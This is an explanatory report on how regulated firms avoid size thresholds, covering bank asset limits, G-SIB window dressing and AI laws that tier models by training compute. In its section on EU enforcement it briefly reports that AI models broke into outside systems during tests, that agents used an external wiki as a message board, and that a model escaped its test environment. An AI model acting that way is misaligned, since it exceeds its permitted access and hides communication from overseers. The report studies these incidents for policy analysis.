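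New bunching appeared below $100 billion, where bank sizes had been fairly evenly spread before, with many banks at around $90 billion. Weaker bunching also appeared below $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed researchers think the difference arises because a bank that reaches $100 billion faces new types of requirement, while at $250 billion the changes mostly make existing requirements stricter.

The bunching at $100 billion also shows the limits of the explanation from 2005. Banks near that size had been under the full Dodd-Frank rules for years and had presumably built the systems to comply. They bunched anyway, so continuing to comply was probably expensive too.

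This evidence comes from very few banks. Four banks crossed $100 billion before the change and five after it, while two crossed $250 billion before and four after. One bank that stayed at $90 billion from 2020 to 2023 would supply 16 quarterly observations, so a few cautious banks could produce most of the new bunching. Pandemic savings and inflation also enlarged banks' balance sheets in those years. The Cleveland Fed did not analyze the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it.

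The change doesn't show that graduated tiers reduce avoidance, either, because regulators relaxed the rules overall when they divided them into steps. Bunching at $50 billion decreased because no requirements started there anymore. To test graduation itself, we would need to compare the same total burden imposed in one step and in several.

The formula that Alvero and colleagues derived implies, roughly, that halving the cost of a step shrinks the range of banks that stay below it by only about 30%. Two half-sized steps would therefore hold back more banks, over a wider total range of sizes, than one full-sized step, but each bank would give up less growth. Only a requirement that rises smoothly with size would remove the reason to stop at a particular point, and Hou and Warusawitharana mention this as one option.

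Regulators may not want to entirely remove banks' reason to stay below a threshold. Morgan and Yang suggest that size-based rules could usefully "lean against size" among the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage. This is a reasonable defense of bunching just below $250 billion, but a much weaker one at $10 billion, where no bank is systemically important and the threshold encouraged some banks to merge.

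## Shrinking the balance sheet on the day it is measured

A bank that grows slowly to stay below an asset threshold gives up business all year. If regulators measure its assets on a single day, it can keep the business and shrink for only a few days. Temporarily changing a measured quantity around the reporting date is called window dressing. The best evidence of it concerns the score that determines which banks are global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and how large a capital surcharge each faces.

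### How the G-SIB score works

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, calculates a score every year for about 80 of the world's largest banks. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. Each bank reports figures for 12 indicators, such as its loans to other financial firms. A revision that took effect in 2021 added a thirteenth, trading volume.
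2. The committee divides each figure by the total for all the banks in the sample, which gives the bank's share of that activity.
3. It combines the shares into a weighted average. The indicators fall into five categories, which count for 20% each.
4. It multiplies the result by 10,000 to express it in basis points.

A score of 235 therefore means the bank's weighted average share is 2.35%. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB, and supervisors can designate a bank with a lower score in exceptional cases.

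The score also puts each G-SIB in a bucket that sets its surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, lists these buckets:

| Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

In the November 2026 assessment, BNP Paribas's surcharge rose to 2% and the Japanese bank MUFG's fell to 1%, according to *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026).

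The method's weakness is that ten of its original 12 indicators, with almost 87% of the weight, record the bank's position only on the last day of its financial year. The other two, payments and underwriting, cover the whole year.

### A ten-point cut in December

The hypothetical bank in this table averages a score of 235 over the year but reports 225 at year-end. Each percentage point of global share adds 20 points to the score.

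| Category | What it measures | Average share (points) | Year-end share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2.20% (44) | 2.15% (43) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 2.75% (55) | 2.65% (53) |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from financial firms; securities issued | 2.50% (50) | 2.35% (47) |
| Complexity | Derivatives; hard-to-value assets; securities held for trading or sale | 2.40% (48) | 2.20% (44) |
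| Substitutability | Assets held for clients; payments; underwriting | 1.90% (38) | 1.90% (38) |
| **Total** | | **235** | **225** |

With a score of 235, the bank would have a surcharge of 1.5%, but because it reports 225, its surcharge is 1.0%. If it has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €2.5 billion less capital for at least a year. It had to lower its score by only about 4%, and it can rebuild its positions in January.

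The scores are relative, so a bank's score rises when other banks shrink and it doesn't. Window dressing by its competitors therefore gives even a reluctant bank more reason to do the same.

### The US method

US banks calculate their surcharge in two ways and apply the higher result. The first method closely follows Basel's. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to change the surcharge, explains the second.

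Instead of dividing most indicators by a global total that changes every year, the second method multiplies them by fixed coefficients, which are based on global totals from 2012 and 2013. A bank's score then depends only on its own activity, so it can predict what a given cut will achieve. Short-term wholesale funding, which takes the place of substitutability, is money that a bank borrows for short periods from sources that may leave quickly. Its score is based on a ratio:

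funding score = 350 × average short-term wholesale funding ÷ average risk-weighted assets

A bank with $300 billion of unstable funding (weighted so that less stable funding counts more) and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets gets 105 points. If its risk-weighted assets grow to $1.2 trillion and its funding stays the same, its score falls to 87.5 points.

The second method gives surcharges about twice as high on average, and it currently determines the surcharge of all eight American G-SIBs. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported that six of them face higher surcharges under American rules than under Basel rules.

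In the US, an increase in a bank's surcharge takes effect a year later than a decrease would, and the bank can cancel it by reporting a lower score in the meantime. The Federal Reserve intends the delay to give banks time to raise capital or reduce their risk, but it also gives a bank that accidentally ends a year just above a boundary another December to move back below it.

### Evidence from Europe

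Garcia and colleagues used supervisory data on 166 banks in the European Union from late 2014 to early 2020. Official scores exist only for year-end, so the researchers estimated a score for every quarter from similar balance sheet items.

Researchers found that without window dressing, up to 13 banks would have faced tougher treatment in at least one year, three by becoming G-SIBs and ten by moving to a higher bucket. Together, they would have needed about €31 billion more capital.

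The figure of 13 depends on what banks outside the EU were doing, which the researchers could not observe. If those banks also shrank at year-end, the European banks' true scores would have fallen by less. Several G-SIBs still dropped a bucket when the researchers assumed that such shrinking was widespread. But banks also shrink somewhat at the end of other quarters, so comparing one quarter-end with another probably understates the change.

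Scores fell by about 5 points at year-end across all 166 banks. They fell by a further 4 points at the banks that report data for the G-SIB assessment, and by another 12 at the G-SIBs. The average G-SIB's score therefore fell by about 20 points in total, and some G-SIBs cut theirs by more than 70.

A fall in December does not prove that a bank was trying to lower its surcharge. Some taxes and levies also depend on year-end figures, and customers may close their own positions before the holidays. The most useful evidence on motive comes from banks that would gain nothing from a lower G-SIB surcharge. A European G-SIB may also have a surcharge for its importance in its home country, and only the higher of the two applies. Garcia and colleagues found that G-SIBs whose national surcharge was at least as high as their G-SIB surcharge did not behave differently from other reporting banks. G-SIBs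 with less room above their capital requirements shrank more than the rest.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues reached similar conclusions about euro area banks in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022). G-SIBs' scores fell by about 12 points relative to those of banks outside the assessment, and the reductions were larger at banks with stronger incentives to lower their scores.

### Separating the surcharge from the season

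Berry, Khan and Rezende compared U.S. G-SIBs with other banks in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges* (2020). They found that G-SIBs mainly cut their over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that banks trade directly with each other and with clients rather than on an exchange. G-SIBs made larger cuts than other banks did, and the cuts grew after the surcharge was introduced.

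G-SIBs differ from smaller banks, though, so their balance sheets might change differently in December even without a surcharge. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) therefore compares large banks with each other. A bank close to a bucket boundary can save a lot of capital with a small cut, while a bank in the middle of a bucket would need a much larger one. Taxes and holidays should affect both in much the same way.

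The researchers used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how much two groups change, in this case banks near a boundary and other banks. As a hypothetical example, suppose that both groups cut their derivatives by 4% each December before 2016, when the surcharge began to take effect, and that afterward the banks near a boundary cut them by 12% and the others by 5%. The first group's cuts grew by 8 percentage points and the second group's by 1, so the method would attribute the 7-point difference to the surcharge.

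Naylor and colleagues used data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. These banks held 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. Before the surcharge, banks near a boundary and other banks behaved in broadly similar ways once the researchers accounted for features such as size and business model. Afterward, the banks near a boundary cut derivatives significantly more than the others. The researchers attribute about €30 trillion of year-end reductions to the surcharge. That amount is around 5% of the global total and half of the entire year-end contraction.

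This is the strongest evidence that the rule itself causes window dressing. It also implies that about half of the December fall in derivatives has other causes, so better measurement of G-SIBs would not eliminate the fall.

### Which positions banks shrink

The €30 trillion is a notional amount, the sum that a contract uses to calculate payments. Two banks that swap interest payments on €100 million report €100 million, even though they never exchange that sum. A large fall in notional amounts can therefore remove much less risk than it seems to. Banks can also cancel contracts that offset each other, which lowers the total but barely changes their net position.

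Cutting derivatives alone does little to lower a bank's score, because they have a weight of 6.67%. A bank with 6% of the world's derivatives gets about 40 points for them, so a 10% cut lowers its score by only about 4. This may be why the European G-SIBs cut almost every category at once. Besides derivatives, the largest cuts were in lending to and borrowing from other financial firms. Much of this business is short-term, so a bank can shrink it by letting loans mature without renewing them.

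Other positions are harder to reduce temporarily. Hard-to-value assets have few ready buyers, and the indicator for securities issued by the bank depends largely on its share price. Banks that trade a lot are therefore better able to window dress than banks that mainly take deposits and make loans. Because scores are relative, their window dressing shifts some of the capital burden onto the less flexible banks.

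The effects spread to other firms through the repo market, where firms borrow cash for short periods by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back. Naylor and colleagues cite research showing that EU banks' repo volumes fall by about 12.5% in the days before a quarter ends, and by 25% at year-end. Clients then find it harder to borrow, prices move sharply, and any shock at the same time can do more damage.

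The G-SIB surcharge probably causes only part of the year-end drop in repos. Naylor and colleagues found a link between the surcharge and repos, but it was less robust than the result for derivatives. Repos also shrink at the end of other quarters, which don't count toward the G-SIB score, and there is strong evidence that another rule, the leverage ratio, causes much of that.

### The American banks' reply

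The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight American G-SIBs, argues that US data show no "smoking gun". It compared scores at the end of the third and fourth quarters from 2018 to 2023 for those eight banks and 29 smaller ones. In both groups, some scores rose and others fell. The smaller banks are far from G-SIB status and have no surcharge to reduce, so the Forum concludes that tax planning, accounting and annual contract renewals could explain the changes.

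The Forum is right that no one can tell from the data why a particular bank shrank in a particular year. But the Forum's test would probably miss window dressing even if it were common, for three reasons.

The Federal Reserve estimates that using averages would raise the banks' scores by only 2–3% under the first method and about 2% under the second. For a bank with a score of 400, 2% is 8 points. A change of that size is easy to overlook among ordinary quarterly changes, but it is enough to move a bank from 435 to 427 and lower its capital requirement by half a percentage point.

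Much of the American score is already based on averages. Short-term wholesale funding makes up about 30% of the banks' scores under the second method, and banks report it as a daily average over the year. They also average their size over the fourth quarter. A comparison of total scores mixes these averages with the derivatives that Berry and colleagues found banks were cutting.

A bank in the middle of a bucket gains nothing by shrinking slightly, so the Forum should not expect every G-SIB's score to fall. A score that rises in December might also have risen further without window dressing. A better test is to compare banks near a bucket boundary with banks far from one, as Naylor and colleagues did.

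The Federal Reserve also reports that scores under the second method tend to cluster just below the upper limit of a band, especially at year-end. This resembles the bunching of banks below asset thresholds. Seasonal habits alone would not explain why the scores cluster just below the limits.

### Using averages

The obvious remedy is to measure banks more often. In March 2024 the Basel Committee asked for comments on using averages of quarter-end, month-end or daily figures, and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

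The choice makes a big difference. Suppose a bank normally scores 235, can cut its score to 225 whenever it likes, and wants to report one below 230. The table shows how often it would have to shrink in a year with 250 business days.

| Basis of the score | Days at 225 needed |
|---|---|
| Year-end only | 1 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 3 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 7 |
| Daily average | 138 |

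With quarter-end or month-end averages, the bank could still window dress, and it might disrupt markets several times a year instead of once. A daily average would require it to stay smaller for more than half the year, which would be the real reduction in activity that the surcharge is meant to encourage.

Requiring averages has reduced window dressing elsewhere. Banks in the EU could calculate their leverage ratio from quarter-end positions, while banks in some other jurisdictions had to use daily averages. Naylor and colleagues cite a study that found the EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others did. Garcia and colleagues cite much older evidence from the United States, where a switch toward quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of capital ratios.

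The Federal Reserve's proposal of March 2026 would require daily averages for the positions that banks can most easily adjust: derivatives, lending and borrowing between financial firms, and securities held for trading or sale. It would accept monthly averages for hard-to-value assets, assets held for clients, securities issued by the bank, and cross-border claims and liabilities. Monthly averaging is most questionable for cross-border claims, because some of them are short-term loans that a bank could let expire before each month-end. The Federal Reserve chose monthly figures partly because banks may have to work out by hand where each guarantor or piece of collateral is located.

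Cost is the main objection to daily figures. The Forum complained about the expense and burden of daily reporting when regulators first suggested it. The Federal Reserve expects only a modest increase in costs, because G-SIBs already track many of these positions every day for other rules. Averages also respond slowly to changes in a bank's business. A bank that sells a large business in November would still have it counted in most of that year's average, and the Federal Reserve asked for comments on whether to adjust for such deals.

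Large banks below the G-SIB cut-off would use an average of four quarter-ends, so those trying to avoid designation could window dress more easily than the G-SIBs. This matters little in the United States if, as the Forum says, no other bank is close to the cut-off. It would matter more in Europe, where Garcia and colleagues found three banks that may have escaped designation by shrinking at year-end.

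### Smaller steps

The Federal Reserve also proposed replacing the 100-point bands in the second method with 20-point bands. The surcharge would rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. A bank that cut its score from 235 to 225 would lower its surcharge from 1.3% to 1.2%. Under the current bands, the same cut would lower it from 1.5% to 1.0%. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the proposal would mean that the cut reduced required capital by $0.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

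This would remove the biggest rewards for window dressing without lowering the average reward. If scores are spread evenly, a 10-point cut crosses a boundary one time in ten under the current bands and saves 0.5 points. Under the proposed bands it crosses a boundary half the time and saves 0.1 points:

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 percentage points

Smaller surcharge steps on their own might lead more banks to window dress, though each by less. A bank in the middle of a current band has no reason to make a small cut now, but with smaller steps it would often gain from one. Smaller steps make more sense together with daily averages, which would make temporary cuts almost useless. The main advantage of smaller steps is fairness, since two banks with nearly the same score would have nearly the same surcharge.

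The first method would keep its 100-point bands to stay consistent with other countries. The Federal Reserve estimates that this method would determine the surcharge for two of the eight banks under the proposal, so those two surcharges could still jump sharply at a band boundary.

### The rest of the proposal

Using averages would raise scores slightly, but other parts of the proposal would lower them by much more. The Federal Reserve would divide most coefficients in the second method by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for economic growth and inflation. It argues that banks' scores have risen partly because the economy has grown, without the banks becoming more dangerous relative to it. It would also reduce the weight of short-term wholesale funding from about 30% to 20%.

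Overall, surcharges would fall by an average of 0.4 percentage points, or $23 billion in total. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that this could make the banks less resilient and a financial crisis more likely or more severe. The banks would gain far more from the new coefficients than they would lose by giving up any window dressing.

The banks disagree about the proposal to measure short-term funding by its dollar amount instead of dividing it by risk-weighted assets. The change would stop a bank from improving its score by adding risky assets, but it would favor banks that have few of them. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support it, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have raised concerns, according to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026). Both sides can make reasonable arguments about risk that would also help them against their competitors.

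### Where the rules stand

The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing on October 16, 2026, and opened a new consultation on the whole scoring method. Its standards are not legally binding, so national regulators still have to write the amendments into their own rules.

The Federal Reserve has not yet adopted its proposal. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026, that she expected a vote on the wider package of bank capital rules by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) adds that she expected the surcharge changes to be final shortly, without giving a date. The changes would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, so even if the Federal Reserve votes in December, most indicators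 in the eight banks' 2026 scores will still depend on their positions on December 31.

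## How AI laws sort models and developers into tiers

Banks have had more than a decade to study their thresholds, but AI developers are only starting to study theirs. California's law on the most advanced AI models took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models that August. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

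All four laws rely on training compute. The EU uses it to pick out models, while the American states combine it with revenue to pick out companies.

### Two routes into the EU's stricter tier

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Software that screens job applicants can therefore count as "high-risk" even if the model behind it is simple. A separate tier, for GPAI models with systemic risk, covers only the most capable models.

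The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" and could significantly affect the EU market. The effect can come from a model's wide reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The definition combines the two meanings of "systemic" that Amazon and the General Court argued over. A popular model reaches many people directly, and a flaw in it can spread to every product built on it.

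The EU AI Act places a model in its systemic-risk tier if technical evaluations show that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission interprets as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), according to the Commission's *Article 51*.

Compute is therefore only evidence of a model's capability, which is the legal criterion. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP also belongs in the tier if it is as capable as the best models, and its provider (the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name) has to notify the Commission. But a provider has little reason to look for evidence that would put its own model under stricter rules, so in practice most models probably enter the tier by crossing the compute threshold.

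**Designation by the Commission.** The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the types of input and output. It also lists the model's evaluation results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it.

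The Commission can still designate a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, which makes it riskier for a developer to stop just below that threshold. But the Commission would have to explain why that particular model was dangerous, so its position would be closer to FSOC's in the MetLife case than to its own in the ByteDance case.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training has finished. The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

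In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It did not change the compute threshold, the designation power or the notification deadline.

### What changes above the threshold

The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a guide to whether something is a general-purpose model at all. Together the two figures create three levels:

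| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None under these rules |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training data |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | All of the above, plus four more duties |

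Article 55 sets out the four extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

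This is a notch, because all four duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, and most of their cost does not depend on how far above it the model is. The notch is bigger for developers who release their models under a free and open-source license. Below 10^25 FLOP, they do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide it to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. They lose all three exemptions when a model enters the systemic-risk tier.

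The maximum fine for a GPAI provider is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage takes over at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A company that stays below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the systemic-risk tier, has fewer duties to breach but faces the same maximum fine.

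### Which models are in the tier

The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list appears to be public yet. The Commission mentioned neither a list nor any designation when it announced in July 2026 that enforcement was about to begin.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. The total must be higher now, since a model that has crossed the threshold stays above it. The number of models subject to the rules today is different, because some of these models may not be on the EU market and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

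The lack of a list makes avoidance harder to detect. Researchers could look for bunching at $10 billion because American banks report their assets every quarter. Many AI developers do not disclose their training compute, and the error in an outside estimate can easily exceed the gap between a model's compute and the threshold. If several developers stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the tier, outsiders might not be able to tell.

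### Enforcement since August 2026

GPAI providers have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalize them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider before issuing such an order. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

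The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office asked providers in the systemic-risk tier additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The tier therefore already affects how the AI Office treats a company, even without a public list.

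Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the same figure for the copyright questions alone, so the safety questions may have gone to fewer companies. The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how developers monitor a model's use after release.

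The Commission has not named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. A company's absence from this first round therefore does not show that the Commission considers its models safe.

These requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). They followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. In September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the requirement to report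 without undue delay.

On September 11 the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the Commission's slow enforcement of the Act and limited resources. How much the tier burdens developers will depend on enforcement. Designated insurers in the United States fought rules that regulators had not yet written, and AI developers may also respond to the enforcement they expect before the Commission has fined anyone.

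### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

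Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only large frontier developers, as defined by revenue, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Revenue is a better indicator of whether a developer can afford to comply than of whether it is dangerous. A well-funded start-up with no products could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid the heaviest duties.

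New York's RAISE Act originally covered companies based on their spending on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

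Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same kind of compute and revenue tests and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Penalties in California and New York are much smaller than in the EU. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%. If developers do rearrange their training to avoid a threshold, they have a much stronger reason to avoid the EU's.

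Two earlier American attempts influenced these laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

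### Regulating models or companies

| Law | Status | What enters the tier | Trigger | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | A model | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Rebuttable presumption, plus judgment |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A company | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Two fixed thresholds |
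| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A company | Compute and revenue above $500 million | Two fixed thresholds |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | A company | Compute and revenue above $500 million | Two fixed thresholds |
| Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | A model | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Fixed threshold |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A model | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Two fixed thresholds |

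Under the EU's approach, a company can have one model in the tier and another outside it, so it can decide for each new model whether crossing the threshold is worthwhile. A bank cannot do this because it has only one balance sheet. Under the state laws, a single frontier model makes the whole company meet the compute test, so a large developer would have to give up frontier models altogether to stay out of the tier, which few would consider.

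The European Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, a power the states lack. A developer that matched the best models using 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be outside all three state tiers, however dangerous its model was, but well above the EU's threshold.

The laws also differ in how they treat unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) points out that this may exclude models that cause harm during testing, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. The Illinois law, by contrast, names development as a trigger. But Huxiu also notes that the states' main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model, so the practical difference is smaller than the definitions suggest.

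### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main attraction of compute is that a developer knows it in advance. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

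A model with 100 billion parameters that takes 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train is 10% below the EU threshold of 10^25. With 120 billion parameters and the same training data, it would take 1.08 × 10^25 and enter the tier. The developer settles these numbers before it reserves the chips, so the EU can require notification before training ends. Regulators cannot test a model's capabilities or count its users that early. A developer that wants to avoid the tier can also use these numbers to plan a model just below the threshold.

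Training cost also rises with compute. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost around $14 million, and reaching 10^26 would cost ten times as much. At these prices, both thresholds exclude nearly all universities and small companies without a written exemption. The spending also produces invoices and electricity bills that a regulator could check.

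Training compute is a looser guide to capability. Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that language models get predictably better at predicting text as developers use more compute, provided they also increase model size and training data. But getting better at predicting text does not reliably make a model better at a particular dangerous skill, and two models trained with the same compute can differ a lot if one has better data or a better design. The AI Act's preamble calls compute only one of the relevant approximations of capability.

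Heim and Koessler concluded in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU's rebuttable presumption comes close to this approach. The state laws are less flexible, but they also impose lighter duties, so misclassifying a model has milder consequences.

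### Keeping the threshold current

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date faster than an asset threshold for banks. As developers build larger data centers, models that are not among the most advanced pass 10^25 FLOP and fill the tier, which is an argument for raising the threshold. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is an argument for lowering it.

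The Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission has said it could change the number or add other thresholds, but the figure was still 10^25 in the text as amended in July 2026. In California, a state agency must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

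The EU's procedure is quicker, and it also makes lobbying easier for companies. American banks had to persuade Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold, whereas AI developers would mainly have to persuade the Commission. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would match California's. It would also end the presumption for every model between the old threshold and the new one. To keep any of those models in the tier, the Commission would need evidence of its capabilities or an individual designation.

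## Reducing counted training compute without losing capability

Two developers can train equally capable models and report very different amounts of compute. The one with the lower figure may have trained more efficiently. It may also have relied on computation that does not count toward the legal total, such as the training of an earlier model used to train the new one. Either way, its model can stay below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer may not have to give up much capability to do this, whereas a bank has to give up assets to stay below an asset threshold.

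### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model's size and uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Processing the token takes about two of the six, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes the other four. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens needs:

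6 × (200 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

A model trained with 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP is 4% below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer then trains it further, using another 10% of that compute, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^25 FLOP. The model enters the stricter tier if the extra training counts.

The other method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Suppose that 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run for 6 million seconds (69 days) at 40% of their peak:

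4,000 × (6 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer can apply the size method separately to each stage of training. The hardware method counts everything the chips did, which makes it harder to leave work out but also harder to subtract work that the law exempts.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the two methods for 23 models. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which could determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it.

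The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider use either method, or another one, as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually used 1.25 × 10^25.

The provider's choice of estimation method can also determine whether a model falls in the tier. Suppose the size method gives 9.6 × 10^24 for a model and the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^25. A provider that wants to stay out of the tier has a reason to use the lower figure. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both figures and take their geometric mean, which here is 1.07 × 10^25, just inside the tier.

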